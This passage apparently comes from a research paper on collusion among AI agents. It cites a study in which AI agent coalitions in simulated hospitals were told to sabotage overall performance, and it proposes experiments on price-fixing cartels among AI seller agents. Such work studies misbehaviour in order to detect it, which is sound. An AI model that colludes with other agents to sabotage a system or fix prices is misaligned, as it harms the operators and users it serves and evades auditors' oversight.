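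A member that controls something the others need can make a coalition much more effective. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated hospitals in which one agent allocated shared resources. They told some coalitions to damage overall performance and measured the shortfall from the best possible result on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall was 0.16 to 0.30 when the coalition included the resource agent. When it included only ordinary departments, the shortfall was 0.13 to 0.20 with GPT models and 0.07 with Kimi K2, the latter no worse than normal operation.

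This shows that membership matters, but the effect isn't necessarily a group interaction, because the resource agent may have been able to do most of the damage alone. To find out, a tester would have to compare that agent acting alone, the departments acting without it, and all of them acting together. In their tests, Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition, but the operator of a real system may not know this.

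### Testing for joint influence in a cartel

The four- and five-seller markets suggest that more agents can weaken collusion, but no experiment described here isolates joint influence. The simplest test keeps the number of sellers at three and replaces two of them with scripted rivals, each of which either holds a high price or cuts it. For each of the four combinations, the tester records how often the third seller cuts its price in the next round. If the rate after both rivals cut clearly differs from what two independent influences would produce, that would be evidence of joint influence.

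The tester must keep the seller's own sales and profit the same in all four conditions, because the seller might otherwise react to lost income instead of its rivals' prices. This is possible in a short test if the seller does not know the demand formula. The tester should also keep the seller's previous price, the length of the prompt and any messages the same.

Another experiment could test whether sharing one market matters in a live cartel. The same three sellers would compete either in one shared market or in three markets of two sellers each, as in the first example. Every pair would be in contact equally often under both arrangements, as in the contact-matched designs described earlier. Each seller would also see the same number of prices and earn the same profit if all three kept to the agreement.

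The temptation to cut prices would still differ, since the discount factor required for collusion is 0.67 in the shared market and 0.5 in the pair markets. The tester could compensate by giving sellers a discount factor of 0.89 in the shared market and 0.8 in the pair markets. In both cases, future losses from a price war would then be four times the immediate gain from undercutting. If the shared market still produced different prices, the size of that temptation could not explain the difference.
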